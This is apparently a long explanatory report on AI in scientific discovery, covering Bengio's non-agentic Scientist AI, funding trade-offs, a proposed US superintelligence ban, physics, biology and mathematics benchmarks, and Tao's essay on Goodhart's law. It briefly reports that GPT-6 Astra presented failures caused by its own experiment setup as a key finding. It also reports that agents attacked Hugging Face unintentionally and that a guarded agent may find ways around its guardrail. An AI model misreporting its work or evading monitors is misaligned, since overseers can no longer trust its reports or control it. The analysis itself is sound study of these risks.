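Despite its name, Scientist AI would be a co-scientist rather than an AI scientist, because people would choose the questions and run the experiments. It would suggest the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty most. A reliable test provides one bit of information if two equally probable theories predict opposite results, but if they predict the same result, the test can't show which is right. Adam, the yeast robot, chose its experiments in a similar way but also carried them out.

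Keeping people in the research cycle would slow it down, and Amodei's forecast for medicine depends on accelerating the whole cycle. The slowdown would be small in mathematics or protein design, where computers can do most of the checking, and larger in biology. Bengio and colleagues would also allow narrow agents, such as a robot that runs only drug tests, with Scientist AI checking their actions. That would regain some speed without giving a general system goals of its own.

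### What the safety argument covers

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that under certain assumptions the training they describe would very probably not produce a dangerous predictor. Their argument is that a great disaster requires many coordinated errors. As a simplified example, suppose a harmful plan gets through only if the system underestimates the danger on 20 separate questions, and it has a one in ten chance of doing so on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰. Training never rewards this pattern of errors, so it does not directly make the pattern more common.

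The weak point of this simplified version is its assumption of independence. If the training data omit a hazard, the system may underestimate it on every question for the same reason. The proof doesn't rule that out, because it measures safety against what the data support rather than against the truth. It also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or deliberate misuse. The method for separating facts from claims is still a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm. The argument is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't yet show that a competitive system of this kind is possible.

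### Bengio's letter and LawZero

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit institute in Montreal, to build the system. LawZero (2025) announced its launch in June 2025 and promised to put safety ahead of commercial demands. It began with $30 million from philanthropic donors, according to Fortune (2025). AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million (US$216 million) in September 2026. The leading companies still spend far more, but the award shows that governments will pay for a different capability goal as well as regulate the existing ones.

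The following month Bengio asked the staff of those companies to consider leaving. His open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admitted that he had long played down the dangers because he wanted to continue the work he loved. He also acknowledged that employees have good reasons to stay, since they have more information and resources than outsiders. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that the United States must get ahead of China, or one company ahead of another, saying that none of them is ready to build such systems safely.

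That reply shows why winning the race might not be a victory, but it doesn't settle what happens after a researcher resigns. The company may replace a worried researcher with an unworried one. But safety researchers are scarce, and one who moves to LawZero helps a project that might otherwise fail for lack of people. The letter is more persuasive for someone whose work mainly helps to get models released than for someone who can stop a release.

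### Choosing which technology comes first

Differential technology development means trying to build protective technologies before dangerous ones, a middle course between building everything and giving some technologies up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002, and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it in 2022 for funders and governments. They recommended advancing technologies that make a dangerous one safer, defend against it or provide a less risky substitute. Scientist AI could do all three, since its designers want it to check AI agents and do some of the agents' work.

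A comparison of two projects shows how timing enters the decision. A funder can bring one of them forward by two years. The first is an AI system that designs viruses to deliver gene therapy, which might also help someone create a deadly virus. The second designs vaccines quickly against any new virus. Assume that:

- without the funder, the virus designer arrives in five years and the vaccine designer in ten;
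- in ordinary use, the virus designer saves 20,000 lives a year and the vaccine designer 5,000;
- while the virus designer exists and the vaccine designer doesn't, each year brings a chance *r* of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people, and after that the danger is negligible.

Funding the virus designer saves 2 × 20,000 = 40,000 lives through gene therapy but lengthens the dangerous period from five years to seven. Funding the vaccine designer saves 2 × 5,000 = 10,000 lives and shortens the period to three.

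| Yearly chance of a pandemic (*r*) | Lives saved by funding the virus designer | Lives saved by funding the vaccine designer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 1% | −160,000 | 210,000 |

The vaccine designer is the better choice if *r* is above 0.075%, although its everyday benefit is a quarter of the virus designer's. If *r* is above 0.2%, funding the virus designer does more harm than good. These figures justify delaying the virus designer until the vaccine designer arrives, after which there is no reason to hold it back. If *r* is 1% and the delay lasts five years, it leads to 100,000 deaths that the virus designer would have prevented, but it avoids an expected 500,000 others.

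A funder rarely knows *r*, and many projects, such as AI work on cryptography, serve both attack and defence. Improving science in general also doesn't remove the need to choose between projects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers whether better scientific institutions would favour defence and so offset the danger of reaching risky technologies sooner. Its author expected this effect to matter but found that it probably made little difference to the results.

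*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for the possibility that harms become harder to deal with once a technology is in wide use, which is another reason to act early. But *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay eventually stops being worthwhile, because each further year of safety research will reduce the danger from AI by less than the yearly risk that some other dangerous technology arrives. It also warns that countries may find it very hard to coordinate a delay.

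### A ban and its "precursors"

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Under the bill, as described in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress but had the support of several employees of AI companies. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely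 wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

The bill also bans "precursors", which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains are any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, including six that the bill lists. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first on the list is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Yet when the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw systems that companies have already built.

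The sponsors could reply that they intend this, because they want to stop development in time, and METR's findings suggest that the trait is real. A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late to prevent it. But the summary also defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which includes AGI. The precursor rule might even prohibit Scientist AI, since Bengio and colleagues hope to use it for research on building smarter systems safely.

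Casar has since said that a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress. That bill would be easier to defend, though it would have to define the term. According to Reason, the present bill uses it once and never defines it.

Bengio and Hinton signed a call, quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), to ban superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". That September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy, under licences like those in medicine and aviation. Such licensing might let a government do without a list of forbidden traits. Regulators would still need to decide what counts as proof,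 but they could revise that decision as they learned more, whereas a statute that carries prison sentences has to be clear from the start.

### Competition from agents

Even a clear line between safe and unsafe systems would not make people want the safe ones. Customers have a reason to prefer an agent, since a system that only answers questions leaves them to do the job themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that many leaders of the major laboratories share Bengio's concerns, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI.

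Bengio and colleagues accept that competition favours more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only way out. They hope a safer source of the same benefits would help, because governments could then restrict agents without giving up on new medicines. Agents might also create demand for Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action could do and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

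However, Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, or the agent may find a way around it. LawZero would therefore have to improve its guardrail as fast as companies with far more computing power improve their agents. In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt an existing frontier model, which means relying on the training methods that Bengio distrusts.

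Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what a person with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. Its designers acknowledge this and recommend guardrails, tight security and legislation. These measures might fail against a determined thief or a government. The design would still remove one danger, because someone would have to build such an agent deliberately, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone intending it.

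### What abstaining costs

People also die when a useful technology is unavailable, as they did while US regulators barred trials of the streptococcus vaccine. Anyone who wants to leave autonomous discovery unbuilt has to count the patients it would save beyond those the best permitted alternative would save. That number may be much smaller than the total autonomous discovery would save.

In the earlier example, an AI scientist programme would bring a treatment for a disease 30 years sooner and prevent an expected 1.5 million deaths. If a programme to build a system without goals had the same chance of success but would bring the treatment only 25 years sooner, it would prevent an expected 1.25 million deaths. Giving up the AI scientist would then mean 250,000 more expected deaths. If the safer system would bring the treatment only five years sooner, the difference would be 1.25 million deaths.

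The case for abstaining is therefore much stronger where a good substitute exists, and it is not yet known whether Scientist AI is one. Bengio wrote in his letter that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", but abstaining also carries a risk of catastrophe. He and his colleagues had acknowledged this in 2025, when they wrote that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a dangerous one that somebody else has built. They want to use Scientist AI to find out whether a safe one is possible.

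## What automated discovery has delivered so far

How much people would lose by not building autonomous discovery systems depends on how well the systems work and whether their results reach anyone who needs them. There is plenty of evidence on how well they work, because researchers can test a new model within days of its release. Evidence of benefit takes longer, since even a successful drug spends years in trials. Results also don't carry over easily from one field to another. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, whereas a chemist may need months to make a new material and then has to interpret the measurements.

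### Physics problems at two dollars each

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. One problem was to redo a published black hole calculation for four spacetime dimensions instead of five. An author of the original paper needed about a day to adapt it. Without hints, the agent had to understand the terse question, change the equations, write a program to solve them and report a number it could not have guessed.

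| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra's attempts cost an average of $2.33 each. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found errors in the experts' solutions. They ran each agent only once, so differences of a few problems between agents may be due to chance. Removing web search changed most scores little, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

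Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist uses known techniques to extend a known result. AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, but as of October 2026 they had made no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In physics research, calculation comes after somebody has built a theory and found a good question to ask about it. When Chandra and colleagues asked agents for new problems, the agents dwelt on details that physicists found uninteresting. They were also poor at switching to an easier, equally interesting problem when the original proved too hard. Chandra and colleagues present this as their experience, not a measurement.

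*PHYRD* (2026) goes a little further towards original work. It has 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that require working out what follows when the theoretical conditions are changed. The remaining failures involve missing arguments and theoretical structure as well as algebra. Tests like these also soon stop being useful. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded the answers on leading physics benchmarks and found that the evaluations were faulty and that the models were close to the maximum score.

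### From the computer to the patient

Biology has fewer clear-cut tests, because somebody has to make the molecule and see what it does. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 (about 11%) attached to their targets in laboratory tests. Attaching to a target is an early requirement for many drugs, but a protein that does so may still be toxic, break down in the body or do nothing useful. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that AI agents in its biology laboratory had found an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses, but Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that the claim is disputed.

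Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has got much further. On 9 September 2026 the first patient received it in a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing before approval. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Xu, Ren and colleagues reported an earlier trial in Nature Medicine in 2025, in which 71 patients took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among those taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among those on the placebo.

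That is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and other drugs for this disease have looked promising at the same stage and then failed in Phase 3. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Insilico's researchers chose the disease and used separate AI tools to find a target and to design the molecule. Rentosertib is therefore evidence that AI can help people find a plausible drug. It doesn't yet support Amodei's forecast that AI will speed up the whole process tenfold, because the trials are proceeding at roughly the usual pace.

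### The record of narrower tools

DeepMind built AlphaFold for a single task, predicting the structures of proteins. Biologists had worked these out through slow laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted structures with a median accuracy score of about 92 out of 100, close to what experiments achieve. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. People had chosen the problem, which had stood for fifty years, and they had an unambiguous way to check the answers.

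A narrow tool can also produce many results that nobody uses. DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time DeepMind published the work. That share is small because nobody has tried to make most of them. But the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's proposals and found that the overwhelming majority were not new, could not be made with current technology or had no evident use. Biologists already wanted what AlphaFold produced, but other researchers had to find out which of GNoME's crystals were useful.

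General models may eventually take over AlphaFold's work. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* describes a benchmark on which they beat the best automated methods from the 1990s rounds of the blind test used to evaluate AlphaFold, but they are still far from beating AlphaFold itself. Ouyang tried a version of Claude Mythos himself and concluded that it was remembering proteins from its training. Recall may be good enough for a biologist studying a familiar protein, but it won't help much with one unlike any in the training data.

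Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using large language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialized tools such as AlphaFold. These counts don't measure how much the tools contributed, which may range from polishing the English to predicting a structure the study depended on.

Narrow tools have delivered more so far, but the comparison is not quite fair. AlphaFold 2 has had six years to prove useful, while the agents that did so well at physics are a few months old.

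### Time saved, ideas left waiting

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

The scientists estimated the hours themselves, and people can be badly wrong about this. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but nobody knows whether people have become better at judging them. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI, also ran the survey with MIT FutureTech. This makes the finding about backlogs more believable, because a seller would not hope for it.

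A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow without science slowing down. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 10 hypotheses a month and tests 8, and with AI it thinks of 20 and tests 12. Its backlog now grows by 8 a month instead of 2, but it also tests 50% more hypotheses. Whether it learns more depends on how well it chooses which 12 to test.

Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as earlier stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. If so, another system that generates hypotheses may be less useful than a faster way to test them. Kitano's plan to explore as many hypotheses as possible depends on robots to do the testing. Many laboratories are buying language model subscriptions to generate hypotheses but not the robots to test them, because a subscription costs far less.

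### More papers on fewer topics

AI may also change what scientists choose to study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics overall and 22% less engagement between scientists.

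The figures for individual scientists can't show that AI caused the difference, because the scientists who adopted it may already have differed from the rest. AI users could publish more even if AI had no effect. In a hypothetical example, 100 scientists in rich laboratories publish six papers each, and 60 of them use AI. Another 100 in poor laboratories publish two papers each, and 10 of them use it. The AI users average 5.4 papers and the others 3.2, a 1.7-fold difference due entirely to which laboratories they work in.

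Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the same people before and after they adopt AI. That removes differences that don't change over time, such as talent, but a scientist may start using AI in the same year as winning a large grant. Giving some laboratories access at random would be more convincing, but nobody can do that for science as a whole, so a study of 41.3 million papers may still be the best evidence about topics.

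The narrowing may have happened because AI needs plenty of data and draws scientists towards subjects that already have it, or because scientists in crowded, data-rich subjects adopted AI first. How much harm a 4.63% reduction does is also unclear, since the count treats trivial and important topics equally. Each scientist can gain from moving to a data-rich subject while science as a whole loses variety, and no individual has much reason to prevent that loss.

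Most of these papers predate today's AI agents, so if AI caused the narrowing, it did so mainly through specialised tools. The narrowing therefore counts against building specialised tools at least as much as against building AI scientists, and it could grow as AI spreads. *Quo Vadis?* reports that AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000.

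### The battery electrolyte

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why topics narrow. It describes the use of AI in science as almost entirely technology-push and blames the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant. Machine learning needs a number to optimise, so researchers who use it are drawn to problems that already have one.

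One example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that would carry lithium ions through a battery in place of today's liquid. AI systems such as MatterGen can propose new materials with almost any property a researcher specifies. A chemist could ask for high ionic conductivity, so that ions pass through easily. But a useful electrolyte must also be stable where it touches the electrodes and practical to make in bulk, and it should preferably be recyclable. Someone has to judge which of these requirements is holding batteries back, because MatterGen doesn't. If researchers choose conductivity because it is the easiest to compute, they may get an excellent conductor that nobody can manufacture in bulk.

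The example illustrates the danger well but doesn't show how common it is, because Bisht and colleagues don't count how many AI projects began with a tool and how many with a need. AlphaFold fits their description poorly because it began with a need.

They also argue that the scientific literature is poor training material for an AI scientist. Journals seldom publish failures, and much laboratory skill never gets written down. An electrolyte recipe may fail in most laboratories without anyone reporting the failure, so a model trained on published papers will keep recommending the recipe. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine learning model on records that included failed attempts to make crystals. The model was then better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

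Bisht and colleagues cite evidence that agents also learn too little from their own failures. Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after evidence refuted it in only 26% of cases.

### Twelve models, similar ideas

Bisht and colleagues then tested whether different AI models have different ideas. They gave 50 materials science papers and 52 biology papers to 12 models from four companies, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses extending each paper. They converted every hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how closely the lists matched in direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. They also estimated how many distinct ideas each set of ten hypotheses contained, counting near-duplicates as little more than one idea.

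| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of repeated answers from one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of answers from different companies' models | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Asking ten models instead of one added less than one idea. This weakens the case for exploring widely by running many AI scientists, as Kitano hopes to do. It also makes a second model a weak check on the first, since the two are likely to favour the same hypotheses.

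Some of the similarity must come from the task, because every model was extending the same paper. Ten human experts might also have made overlapping suggestions, but the experiment compared models only with one another. Bisht and colleagues suspect the similarity comes from a training stage in which developers reward the answers people prefer, which pulls models towards conventional opinion. Their results are consistent with that, but comparing the same model before and after this stage would test it directly.

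They call autonomous discovery "a goal worth pursuing", partly because expert judgment is scarce and scientists' careers discourage long, risky projects, but they object to present designs. They want developers to train models with scientific simulators and give each model an explicit record of its beliefs, to be updated after every experiment. They would also require AI scientists to register every hypothesis publicly before testing it, so that failures stay on the record.

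Bisht and colleagues predict that larger models alone won't solve these problems. The physics results are impressive but don't refute this prediction, because people chose all 50 problems and each had an answer a computer could check. Bisht and colleagues expect AI to do well under those conditions, and they don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics.

### AI research on AI

Research on AI itself suits automation better than chemistry does, because the experiments run on computers and often produce a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models and human experts design experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is one part of what researchers call taste. It used eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The models and experts only described their experiments, and the same coding agent ran them for everyone, so programming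 skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared models with the best human attempt. A model that needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40 would be twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

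The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends are possible because a model can reach the expert's score much sooner than its predecessor did and then improve little further. The efficiency gains help laboratories that are short of computing power a lot, but the trend in final scores matters more for anyone hoping for discoveries beyond human reach.

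Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI model label 540 of the solutions that models submitted. It labeled none of them as having a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions had one either, so the reason may be that the tasks don't call for invention, rather than that AI lacks creativity.

The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could mistake luck for progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, but it would matter because real research seldom comes with a ready-made score. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of problem.

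In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

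Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in a second round in November met the standard on any task, though Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in any system that reviews its own papers, such as Sakana's AI Scientist.

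Models evidently do best when they can track their progress with a score, and worst when they have to decide what matters. That weakness may not last long, given the improvement between the two rounds. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Automated AI research already has an effect outside such tests, if METR is right that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But its immediate product is better AI, which helps patients only if somebody uses it to work on their diseases. Faster progress in AI also brings the dangers of powerful AI sooner, along with the cures.

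### Cryptography, where one ability does both

In cryptography the same ability can protect people or endanger them, depending on whose system it breaks. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

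Halving a key's strength in bits makes an attack far more than twice as easy, because each bit doubles the attacker's work. A fall from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes the attack about 18 billion billion times easier. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the designers of the signature scheme HAWK withdrew it the next day. No one had deployed HAWK, so the discovery was almost entirely beneficial. Governments and companies might otherwise have spent years installing a scheme that an attacker could break.

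The same discovery about a system already in use would be much more dangerous. Suppose banks need three years to replace a broken scheme, and criminals find the weakness one year after the banks do. The banks are then exposed for two years. Finding a weakness first protects them fully only if they can replace the scheme before criminals find it too.

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies replied on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which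 announced no pause and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This replacement claim is more convincing here than in most fields, because a rival can look for weaknesses in secret, without a factory or clinical trial. A pause would also leave existing weaknesses in place and slow the people most likely to report them.

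The agency's request still has some merit. Each new attack gives a thief more to steal from the companies, and researchers can find weaknesses faster than banks and governments can replace their systems. Restricting the findings helps only until somebody else makes the same discovery. An attack like the one on HAWK costs about $100,000, so many governments and some criminal groups could afford to try one as soon as they have a comparable model.

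## Whether correct answers are enough without human understanding

Most tests of AI in science count any correct answer as a success. In 2026 many leading mathematicians objected to this measure. They accept that AI can solve major problems in their subject but doubt that developers should make solving them the target. The dispute is about what discovery is for. Correct answers from a machine can be enough for someone who only wants results to use, but not for someone who wants people to understand the world.

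### What AI had proved by December 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026), whose results each settled or substantially advanced a long-standing problem. In September it announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid (*OpenProblemBench*, 2026).

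The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers noted that the most celebrated results up to August were nearly all counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. People can often check a counterexample directly, but they need someone to explain a long proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a very long proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

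The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Volunteers certified it in about a day, as they explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers.

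The hypothesis is true, but specialists can't yet follow Alpöge's argument for it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". He also posted a short outline, but one expert told Quanta Magazine's blog *Transformation* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

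Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is useful even to mathematicians who don't understand Alpöge's proof of it. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis holds, a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is off by less than √*x* ln *x* / (8π), for all but small values of *x*. There are about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, far too many to count, but mathematicians now know that the formula's estimate is off by less than 4 × 10²⁰, or about three parts in a billion billion.

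### Tao's question about goals

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had warned of such a case in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an August essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. He wrote that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain.

Tao begins by setting aside the question of what AI can do. People had argued about it at length, mostly from uncontrolled evidence, and sometimes confused what AI could do with what they wanted it to do. He therefore asks readers to suppose, whether or not they believe or welcome it, that AI will soon manage a reasonable share of research-level mathematics at a reasonable cost. Mathematicians would then have to decide what they are trying to achieve.

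He offers a partial list of aims:

- solving problems;
- developing theories and techniques;
- understanding the world;
- sustaining a community of mathematicians;
- training the next generation;
- adding to a shared body of knowledge;
- creating works of lasting beauty.

In the past, progress towards one aim usually brought progress towards the others. Solving a hard problem often required inventing a technique, which other researchers adopted and taught to students. Mathematicians could therefore advance all of these aims by rewarding people for solving problems.

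Tao fears that AI will break this connection through Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a hospital that must see emergency patients within four hours of arrival can meet the target by keeping them waiting outside in ambulances. This improves the recorded waiting times without helping the patients.

He gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to have this effect. Generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what people wanted to measure. AI companies also have financial reasons to pursue achievements they can demonstrate and quote, such as solved problems, which are easier to advertise than well-trained students.

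A proof checker deals with part of the technical problem because it rejects false proofs, however convincing they look. But no program can check whether people have understood a proof. The commercial reason applies with or without a checker.

### Five versions of one goal

Tao then tries to write down what mathematicians want from problem-solving. Each attempt fails in a way that leads to the next.

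| What mathematicians should aim for | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Solve as many unsolved problems as possible | Many of the solutions are wrong |
| Also verify the solutions | Nobody understands them |
| Also communicate them clearly | Other mathematicians don't use them in their own work |
| Also have the community digest and accept them | They never become part of what students learn |
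| Also incorporate them into the definitive theory of the field | Tao leaves this open |

The words "as many as possible" no longer appear from the fourth version onwards. Tao doesn't comment on this, but it follows from his argument, because a machine can produce and check any number of proofs, while mathematicians can absorb only a limited number each year.

Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the novel ones. He expects this to improve, but he thinks a proof can also be too polished. When human authors struggle with a step, they usually leave some trace, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which shows readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao came to understand how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling furiously with his papers.

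The last stage is the slowest. Mathematicians find the right proof of a result, which is seldom the first one, then restate the result in its natural generality and connect it to related results. Tao considers this the most valuable part of the process. He points out that AI systems depend on it too, because they learned their mathematics from theories people had refined this way.

If AI makes proofs abundant, each stage of mathematical work will produce more than the next can handle. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for explaining, refereeing and refining proofs. He also suggests that people publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By that standard, a verified proof that no person can explain is incomplete.

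The rule works well for journals, where an unexplained proof would waste the referees' time. But if it had applied to every kind of release, it would have kept Alpöge's proof from the people most likely to work out what it means. Quanta Magazine reports that Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, has a milder requirement that people state how much of a paper they understand when they submit it.

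### How First Proof grades the machines

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, offers the best controlled evidence on the early stages of Tao's process. Researchers contribute problems they have solved but not published. AI systems then try to prove the results without human help, and experts referee the proofs.

In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues tested four systems on ten problems. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One solution took a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

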